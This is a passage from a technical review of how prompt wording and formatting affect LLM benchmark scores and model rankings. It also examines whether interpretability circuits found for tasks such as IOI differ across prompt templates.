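In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting alone, such as spacing, separators and capital letters, could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points, though typical spreads were smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and ran 20 models on 6.5 million prompts. They found that both the scores and the ranking of the models changed with the paraphrase. They recommended the best score for a developer who will pick one wording for a product, and an average over wordings for someone comparing models in general.

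Polo and colleagues (2024) estimated the whole distribution of a model's accuracy over many instruction templates. To save money, they ran only some of the question-template pairs and predicted the rest with a statistical model. In *RELIABLEEVAL*, Lior, Habba and colleagues propose a method for estimating how many rewordings an evaluation needs.

GPT-4 was sensitive to wording even when it only had to count. The 28-point gap that Ball and colleagues found for lists of 20 words comes from a larger experiment:

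| List length | First wording | Second wording | First wording, other words | First wording, 70% mangoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

The second wording puts the list first, so the gain may come from the order rather than the words. The "other words" are different fillers, "airedale" and "aspidistra" in place of "mango" and "peach". This change lowered GPT-4's score by almost 19 points at length 20 but made no significant difference at length 10. Making mangoes more common than peaches lowered accuracy at the three shorter lengths and raised it at the two longer ones.

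The second wording added 7.6 points at length 10 and 28 points at length 20, but it multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.5 at both lengths. GPT-4 was already right 89% of the time at length 10, so it had little room to improve. A model that scores near 100% can therefore look insensitive to wording in percentage points even if the wording affects its odds just as much.

### Thousands of prompts for each question

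Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) released *DOVE*, a collection of 250 million model answers to 100 questions from each of 78 datasets. They varied the answer options' labels (such as letters or Roman numerals), separators and order, the wording of the instruction, and whether the prompt included worked examples. The combinations give more than 6,500 prompts per question. All the models were small, with one to eight billion parameters.

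On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the accuracy of the model OLMo ranged from 1% to 99% across thousands of prompts. These prompts differed in the order of the answer options as well as in wording, and one of the orders always put the correct answer first. A model that always picks the first option would score near 100% with that order and near zero if the correct answer always came later, so rewording the instruction may have a much smaller effect than the full range. The range also depends on the two most extreme prompts, so it grows with the number of prompts. When Habba and colleagues compared the instruction wordings alone, averaging over everything else, the accuracy of Mistral's 7B model differed by 8 points.

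Worked examples made scores more stable on most datasets, probably because they show the model what form of answer to give. On several datasets, scores still varied by more than 20 points across wordings.

### Right answers that the scoring missed

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. For multiple-choice tests, a common method compares the probabilities the model gives the candidate answers, such as "A" and "B", as the next text after the prompt. Those probabilities may be a poor guide to the model's answer if it was about to write "The correct option is B". For open questions, a program often looks for a fixed pattern and marks everything else as wrong. In both cases, rewording the prompt can change the form of the answer, and therefore the score, even if the model's choice stays the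 same.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 instruction templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual methods and then with a judge model, which read each response and decided whether it matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, but 12 values with so small a standard deviation cannot span more than about 2.5, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

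This comparison changes more than how answers are matched, because the model writes an answer for the judge but not for the probability method. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, isolate the effect of matching better. The usual scoring there already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and the scores were about as stable as with the judge.

Correctness still changed with the wording when people checked the answers by hand instead of relying on pattern-matching. They read the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA, which is much harder, only 52% did. Rigid matching explains the large swings in average scores, but not all the changes in individual answers.

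Forcing the model to answer in the required form is another possible remedy, but it can also distort the score. Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, used 8 to 18 instruction templates per task, each with a rule that limited what the model could write. On Japanese common-sense questions, the rule raised one Llama-2 model's average accuracy from 38.5% to 54.0%. It lowered the average accuracy of LLM-jp-13B-inst, a Japanese model, from 78.3% to 20.2%, about chance level.

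The wording of a judge model's instructions can also affect scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares scores for the same answer under five similarly worded rubrics. A study that uses a judge to measure the effect of question wording should therefore keep the judge's instructions fixed or vary them separately.

### Rewording the questions themselves

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions of three benchmarks in two ways and tested 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average. Changing only the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, lowered it by 1.6 points. The researchers conclude that the models depend more on familiar words than on an understanding of grammar.

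However, the synonyms sometimes removed knowledge that the question was meant to test. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option changed from "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation", even though the rewriting model's instructions were to keep technical terms. A student who knew Maslow's theory by name could easily get the new version wrong.

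The loss of technical terms may also explain why larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, since removing a term can only hurt a model that could use the term to answer. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about the same as guessing among four options, and lost 0.9 points. GPT-5-mini scored 80.0% on the original questions and lost 9.3 points.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made a wider range of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Some changes damage the text with typos, deleted words or stray spaces. Others pad the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, add a persona or an emotional appeal, or paraphrase the question. For each type of change, they report the drop from the original score to the score on the worst version. For Claude Opus 4.5, this drop was 6.5 points for damaged text, 1.9 for padding, 1.6 for an added persona or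 emotional appeal, and 0.4 for paraphrases. The damage to the text was severe, since the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. Most of the six open models also lost less than a point when the question was paraphrased.

Some of the largest drops again look like failures of answer format. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also had worked examples, accuracy was 10.7%, about half of what guessing would give. Poor reasoning alone rarely makes a model that much worse than chance, so the model probably often failed to put its answer inside the tag that the scoring program required.

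Programming tests are more fragile because the model has to reuse text from the prompt. Damaging the prompt text reduced Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied split or misspelt names into their programs, which then failed to run even when the logic was right.

### What a large share of variance means

Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open models' answers to changes in the prompt, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares don't mean that benchmark scores vary that much. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* is the question and *P* the version of the prompt, the calculation is

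$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(E_P[Y \mid D]\big) + E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term is the variance between questions in how often the model answers correctly. The second is the average variance between answers to the same question. The reported share is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and gets each of the other 400 right under half of the wordings, missing different ones each time. Its accuracy is 80% and the total variance is 0.16. The second term is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the prompt accounts for over 60% of the variance. Yet the model's score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of only one point, because the failures largely cancel out in the average.

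Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy on the six benchmarks has a standard deviation of 2.1 points across the 15 changes. That corresponds to about 0.25% of the variance of a single answer, although shifts on individual benchmarks are probably larger. Nearly all of the "more than a quarter" therefore comes from individual questions changing between right and wrong. This agrees with Messing's result that wording by itself accounts for less than 1% of the variance on MMLU. The "more than a quarter" is also an upper bound, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from chance in the answers.

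Changes in individual answers still matter to someone who asks a question once, but much less to someone who wants to know a model's average score.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, did measure chance separately. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses of a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten prompts 100 times, and an automated system rated the originality of the ideas:

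| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Model and prompt together | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance between repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% mostly reflects differences in prompting strategy rather than wording. Only four of the ten prompts make small changes to the basic one, such as a rephrasing or some spelling errors. Five use a different strategy, and one of these tells the model to avoid generic ideas, which ought to make the answers more original.

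Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share. They computed it by resampling answers within each combination of model and prompt, so it is much too narrow for a claim about prompts in general.

### Recent reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have given some of the most stable scores. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One instruction simply asked for the answer. Another assigned the model the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third demanded a single letter. The table also includes the results of Romanou and colleagues for the original questions and three paraphrases:

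| Model | Test | What changed | Range of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | LSAT | Instructions | 98.6% to 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LSAT | Instructions | 97.8% to 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LSAT | Instructions | 97.8% to 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | Wording of the questions | 78.3% to 78.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | Wording of the questions | 68.3% to 74.0% |

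Ku also checked whether the data ruled out a difference of more than two points between instructions. The data did rule this out for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but scores this close to 100% have little room to vary.

The two smallest models scored between 57% and 63%, so their scores had more room to change. Each varied by only about 1.5 points across the three instructions, although the data were too noisy to rule out a difference of two points. On a separate test with 77 questions, one of them had scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three instructions, a significant difference (*p* = 0.010). On the 1,037 questions, the same model scored between 62% and 63%. When eight models are tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in three.

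*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on a small reasoning model, also reports little variation between prompts on benchmarks where scores are not close to the maximum. It compares three models under prompts that differ in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the problem, with eight runs per prompt. On GPQA, MMLU-Pro and a set of competition problems, the standard deviation between prompts was 0.4 to 0.8 points for Nemotron, 0.3 to 0.6 for a Qwen3 model and 1.1 to 1.9 for GPT-OSS 20B. Some of this variation is chance, even after averaging over eight runs.

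Reasoning may be part of the explanation, since GPT-5 was much less stable when Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, but the tests were different, so the comparison is weak. When they let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step on damaged text, its average score loss fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Newer models can still fail badly with a particular format. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. When one task was retested with a simpler prompt and no examples, GPT-5.4's share of "yes" answers fell from 98.7% to 45.5%, close to the correct share of about half, and its accuracy recovered. Answer matching does not seem to be the cause, since GPT-5.4's original answers were usable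 but almost always "yes". The prompt with worked examples appears to have caused the errors, although worked examples made small models' scores steadier in DOVE.

### When the ranking changes

Kostić and colleagues measured both the average loss and the agreement between the rankings before and after rewording:

| Benchmark | Change to the questions | Average loss | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
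| MMLU | Synonyms | 7.7 points | 0.98 |
| MMLU | Sentence structure | 1.6 points | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (reading) | Synonyms | 3.4 points | 0.93 |
| SQuAD (reading) | Sentence structure | 2.7 points | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (clinical cases) | Synonyms | 1.3 out of 50 | 0.89 |
| AMEGA (clinical cases) | Sentence structure | 0.5 out of 50 | 0.87 |

*Kendall's τ* is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs reversed, and 0.87 means about 16. Synonyms on MMLU caused the largest average loss but hardly changed the ranking. More pairs reversed on the clinical cases, where the losses were much smaller, partly because that benchmark has only 135 questions and chance affects the order more.

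Hua and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers it to 0.8. For the same four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different wordings was 0.30 with the usual scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so answer matching does not account for all the instability. The four models' average scores on ARC-Challenge ran from 83% to 90%, and most of the gaps between them were larger than the effect of wording. Scores on GPQA may be closer together, which would make reversals more likely.

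Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two adjacent models counts as a change, though it leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. The average correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, but only 0.63 when the prompt began and ended with blank lines. Rankings also change when models do best with different formats. In DOVE, Greek letters were the best option labels for one model but only the third best for Mistral.

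How often a rewording reverses the ranking of two models depends on the gap between their scores and on how much each score moves independently of the other. Suppose two models' average scores over all wordings differ by two points. If each score varies between wordings by 0.4 points, roughly as Nemotron's does on GPQA, the worse model will almost never come out ahead. If each varies by 1.9 points, as GPT-OSS 20B's does on the same test, the worse model will lead under about 23% of wordings. If both models' scores were averaged over the same 12 randomly chosen wordings, the worse model would lead only about 0.5% of the time.

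## Whether one task uses different circuits under different templates

Researchers usually choose a circuit's edges by their average scores over a whole templated dataset. If the model handles some templates one way and the rest another, the resulting circuit may not describe how the model processes any of the prompts. An average test score, by contrast, is still meaningful when some templates are harder than others.

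### What the average leaves out

Suppose that half of a dataset's prompts come from template A and half from template B, and that four edges have these average scores:

| Edge | Template A | Template B | Whole dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

A researcher who keeps every edge whose average score has an absolute value above 0.1 gets a circuit of edges 1, 2 and 3. The circuit doesn't show that edge 2 matters only for template A and edge 3 only for template B. It also omits edge 4, which matters for both templates but has effects of opposite sign that cancel in the average. Generating more prompts from the same two templates makes the averages more precise but fixes neither problem. The threshold can also exclude rare mechanisms. If an edge scores 0.60 on one of 15 templates and zero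 on the others, its average is 0.04, which is too low for the edge to be kept.

The usual check on a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that it reproduces. Measuring faithfulness on the whole dataset can also hide differences between templates. If a circuit's faithfulness is 0.95 on template A and 0.45 on template B, and the full model's effect is equally large on both, its faithfulness on the whole dataset is 0.70.

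### Circuits found one prompt at a time

Wu and colleagues selected a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. They used 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks (subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than) and measured the overlap between all pairs of circuits. They did this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. In all six combinations of task and model, the circuits grouped by template.

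The division was sharpest for agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no edges in common across groups.

The list of templates suggests a possible reason for the two groups. In six of the 15 base forms, the clean and corrupted prompts differ in the last noun, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". In the other nine they differ earlier, as in "The key next to the cabinets" and "The keys next to the cabinets". When the last word determines the verb, the information is already at the position where the model makes its prediction, but when an earlier word does, attention heads have to move the information there. If this explains the two groups, their templates differ in the problem they pose as well as in their wording.

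The results for the other two tasks call for some caution. The greater-than prompts share a single sentence form, so any grouping must come from the fillers, such as the digits of the year. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues compared circuits of 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the model, and even these fell short of the target of an average faithfulness within 0.2 of a perfect score.

Wu and colleagues also took the circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". The full model favoured the correct verb form on the second prompt by 0.12 in probability, but with this circuit it favoured the wrong form by 0.22. They conclude that the circuit had the opposite of its intended effect. The example does show that the circuit failed to transfer, but the circuit may simply have had no effect. The test fixes every edge outside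 the circuit at its value for the corrupted prompt, for which the other verb form is correct. If the circuit contributed nothing, the model would score as it does on the corrupted prompt, and so would probably favour that other form.

#### Sparse models

Training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero tends to give it smaller circuits, and one reason might be that the model uses the same circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on small models trained to write Python code. In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and in the other it has to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates, with about 5% of all edges in each circuit:

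| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary weights | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| The same, with sparse activations too | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Sparsity did not make the circuits overlap more in this comparison. Among the sparse models, however, cutting the nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second. But the overlap between circuits for *different* tasks rose by about as much as the overlap for quotation marks. Each remaining component may simply have been used for more tasks.

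#### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits without corrupted prompts. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it removes the contributions of earlier components, the most influential first, until the head stops attending to a given word. The removed contributions become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that supplied them. It also records the signal each edge carries, which is a direction in the head's input. Two prompts can use the same edge with different signals.

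They generated 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by their overlap in edges and signals.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, into ABBA and BABA prompts, but not clearly by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Google's larger Gemma-2 2B, neither division was clean. A researcher therefore can't tell from the list of templates alone which differences affect a model's circuits. A study of GPT-2 small that used 15 wordings in one name order would cover only one of the two groups.

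Name order also affected circuits more than language did. When Franco and colleagues gave IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese to mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

Two circuits can share a head but use it differently. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) copies the indirect object's name into the answer for both name orders. Franco and colleagues compared the signals that determine what this head attends to in one representative circuit from each group, and found that they pointed in roughly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative). In the BABA circuit, the correct name comes second, and several earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". In the ABBA circuit, the correct name comes first, so this signal can't identify it, and the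 head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

These descriptions are only suggestive. A language model wrote them, and just 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance in the paper's statistical test. The comparison of directions does not use the descriptions, but it relies on two representative prompts.

### One faithful circuit for two unrelated tasks

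If the mechanisms really differ between templates, high faithfulness on the pooled dataset might seem to rule out a mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by deliberately mixing tasks that need different circuits. One task was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which a prompt says which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. They found one circuit from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 entity-binding prompts, and one from 300 of each. All three circuits had 5% of the model's edges. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

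| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless for the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. This is because the mixed circuit mostly combines the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The important parts of both circuits fit within 5% of the model's edges.

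A circuit found from mixed data can be as faithful on one task as a circuit found from that task alone, even when the mixture is unbalanced. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with prompts that require GPT-2 small to continue a repeated list of names. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found from IOI alone, and at 40% the two were equally faithful.

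The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair under EAP-IG, but not for all of them under EAP, a cruder approximation. With EAP, a circuit from the same mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. In another pair, each single-task circuit worked to some extent on the other task, so there was little to combine. Researchers therefore can't rely on averaging to combine mechanisms, or treat a high faithfulness score as evidence of a single mechanism.

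### Circuits tested on other versions of the same task

Rai and colleagues then applied the same test within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and measured its faithfulness on other variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold, which they set by resampling the 200 test prompts.

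| Task | Both directions worked | One direction worked | Neither worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but only 19 of the pairs test wording, by changing the phrasing, name order, voice, punctuation or labels. In the other 117, the variants differ in complexity, such as the number of people or boxes, or in the position of the item that the prompt asks about. Some of the 19 also change more than the wording. In the passive variant of IOI, for example, the model has to complete "John was given drink by" with "Mary", who is now the giver instead of the recipient.

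The 136 pairs are also far from independent. Entity binding accounts for 101 of them, and 56 of those come from eight variants in two models. Each variant asks about a different position in a list of eight boxes. One unusual circuit among these can affect seven pairs. Treating the 136 pairs as separate evidence would repeat the mistake of resampling items.

The failures vary widely in size. The median noise threshold is 5.6 percentage points, so a drop from 0.92 to 0.85 would often count as a failure. In Qwen, by contrast, the circuit for the first position in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth position. The threshold leaves out part of the noise, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but not the 600 prompts that determined each circuit.

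Two variants may share a mechanism even when a circuit transfers in only one direction, because the harder variant may need everything the easier one needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit from a group of mostly three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but a circuit from a group of mostly two-number sums did not work on three-number sums.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms. Four are in IOI, including the change from names to "Person X" and "Person Y", and three are pairs of positions in entity binding. Rai and colleagues tested whether they could detect the difference without labels by grouping a mixture of prompts with similar edge scores. For all seven pairs, most prompts from the two variants ended up in different groups. In four of the seven, the circuits from these groups clearly worked on different variants,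 whereas circuits from random groups did so in only two. For the remaining pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random.

### How much the circuits share

Two different circuits can still overlap substantially. In Rai and colleagues' data, even the pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median Jaccard index of 0.45, meaning each circuit shared about 62% of its edges with the other. Two random circuits of that size would share 5%. The median was only slightly higher, at 0.54, for pairs that transferred in both directions, so overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer.

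Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, argue more directly for a shared core. They picked one IOI prompt at random and compared seven 500-edge circuits in GPT-2 small: one from that prompt, five from other IOI prompts, and one from edge scores averaged over 1,000 prompts. All seven circuits shared 66 edges, whereas circuits with randomly selected edges would almost never share even one. Over many prompts, the average Jaccard index was about 0.3, and 30% to 50% of the edges in a single prompt's circuit also appeared in the averaged circuit.

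Their results also suggest that circuits from single prompts are noisy. With 1,000 edges, such a circuit recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on its own prompt, while the averaged circuit recovered about 65% of performance on the whole dataset. A circuit from a different IOI prompt sometimes explained a prompt better than the prompt's own circuit did. Some of the variation between single-prompt circuits is therefore error in the edge scores. But random error would lower the overlap between all circuits alike, so it can't explain why they group by template.

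Franco and colleagues' results are also consistent with the templates sharing a core set of components. In GPT-2 small, head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in the ABBA and BABA circuits, and head 9.9 had the same role in both. The templates were harder to tell apart when they described circuits only by their heads and MLPs than when they included edges and signals. Researchers may therefore find one IOI circuit in a model if they list only the important heads, but two if they also track the signals.

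However, shared edges are weak evidence that a model does a task the same way under different templates, because unrelated tasks share edges too. When Rai and colleagues mixed examples from two tasks and used EAP-IG to find a circuit, between 24% and 41% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to both single-task circuits. Some edges probably do processing that almost any task requires, such as identifying each word. To show that a core is specific to IOI, researchers would need to remove the edges that also appear in circuits for other tasks and see what remains.

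### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because very different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues searched for subgraphs of GPT-2 small that could do IOI with every other edge set to zero, and penalised reusing edges from an earlier search. They found two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. These shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04, while random subgraphs of the same sizes would share about 46.

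Both searches used the same task and templates, so a change of template can't explain the low overlap. Changing only the names in the prompts also changed which edges EAP selected. So an index of 0.04 between the circuits for two templates would not, on its own, show that the model handles the templates differently.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that no small set of edges is essential to the task, but their results look more like evidence of a very small core than of none. In 20 searches without the penalty, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one subgraph and 20 appeared in every subgraph. With the penalty, the number in every subgraph fell to 11. Each subgraph contained only about 3% of the model's edges, so chance alone would almost never put any edge in all 20. With those 11 edges alone, the model chose the right name in over 90% of prompts.

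Chen and colleagues reduced the core further, to a chain of three edges from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This chain gave the right name in 86.7% of prompts. When they searched again without these edges, they found no subgraph that did IOI with more than 80% accuracy. But when they searched on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, still excluding the three edges, they found sparse subgraphs that worked well for each, so the edges had looked indispensable only because the dataset pooled the two name orders.

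The three-edge chain also shows that a circuit may pass an accuracy test without any of the steps that locate the indirect object in the full model. Wang and colleagues found in the original IOI study that head 10.7 lowers the score of names it attends to. With all its other inputs set to zero, the head can't attend selectively, so it probably spreads its attention over the whole prompt and penalises the name that occurs twice. That would usually leave the right name with the higher score.

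Circuits found for the same task overlap more when they must reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for IOI circuits with another method, edge pruning, under two objectives. When a circuit only had to favour the right name, the two least similar circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every next word, the lowest index was 0.34. Part of the apparent freedom to choose between circuits therefore comes from using the weaker objective.

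The existence of many adequate circuits doesn't explain the results of Wu and colleagues or Franco and colleagues, though. In both studies, the same procedure with the same settings gave similar circuits for prompts from one group of templates and different circuits for another. If the procedure were picking arbitrarily among equally good circuits, we wouldn't expect its choices to depend on template or name order.

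The transfer tests are weaker evidence because several circuits can be equally faithful on the same template. Suppose two circuits are equally faithful on active sentences, but only one also works on passive sentences. If the method selects the one that works only on active sentences, the transfer fails even though a common circuit exists. Searching on both kinds of sentence together would probably find a circuit that works on both. But the joint search on addition and entity binding also found a circuit that works on both tasks, so success would not show a common mechanism.

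The evidence best supports the view that models reuse many components across templates but route different information through them, and that a circuit averaged across templates combines these routes. It is less clear how separate these routes are. The best test would be to change one signal and check whether the effect on the answer depends on the template, since this doesn't require choosing a complete circuit first.

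Most of this work uses very small models, such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have fewer than 200 million parameters. The largest models studied have seven or eight billion and date from 2024. Larger models might use one method for more kinds of sentence, but the IOI results are weak evidence either way. Rai and colleagues tested seven pairs of IOI variants in each model. None transferred in both directions in GPT-2 small, one did in Llama, and two did in Qwen.

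## Putting template-level uncertainty on circuits, probes and steering vectors

A circuit averaged over 15 templates might look different with 15 others, so it needs an error bar as much as a benchmark score does. Researchers have begun to measure how stable circuits are, but they mostly resample prompts rather than templates. The same gap exists for probes (classifiers trained on a model's activations) and steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change the model's behaviour).

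### Resampled, regenerated and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG many times on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the data by resampling prompts with an ordinary bootstrap, generating new datasets, or paraphrasing the prompts, and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. At face value, rewording the prompts changes a circuit less than resampling them, and this is odd if different templates use different circuits.

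The three averages cover different cases, because the agreement prompts had no paraphrases. Five combinations of task and model had all three treatments:

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets | Circuit error, paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
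| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap still gives by far the lowest overlap, and repeated prompts alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 0.43 and 0.75. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the originals, but this repetition is how the bootstrap imitates the variation between datasets. Whether prompts are resampled or newly generated, the variance of an edge's average score is the variance of its scores on single prompts divided by the number of prompts. Two bootstrap samples should give circuits that differ about as much as circuits from two new datasets of the same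 size.

Another possible explanation, at least for IOI, is that the bootstrapped prompts came from a different source than the others. In the two Llama models, the circuit disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the bootstrapped prompts but on only 15% to 22% of the others, and resampling a dataset shouldn't change the average error that much. Méloux and colleagues used both a ready-made IOI dataset and the original generator, so they may have bootstrapped the ready-made dataset and taken the other prompts from the generator. For greater-than, the errors are similar in all three columns, but the bootstrap overlap is still lower. Larger new datasets would produce that lower overlap, but the paper does not give their sizes.

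It is safer to compare the paraphrases (0.80) with the new datasets (0.75). This comparison gives no sign that paraphrasing makes circuits less stable, but it might not detect the effect of changing the template. Méloux and colleagues don't describe how they made the paraphrases. If each paraphrase kept the original prompt's names or numbers, the paraphrased datasets shared their fillers, which would raise the overlap.

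Mixing paraphrases in one dataset also hides the differences between them. Suppose an edge's score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4. If each of 1,000 prompts gets its own randomly chosen wording, the wordings shift the edge's average by only about 0.4/√1000, or 0.013, whereas switching the whole dataset to one new wording typically shifts it by 0.4. Circuits found on different mixed datasets can therefore overlap heavily even if the circuits for individual templates are very different.

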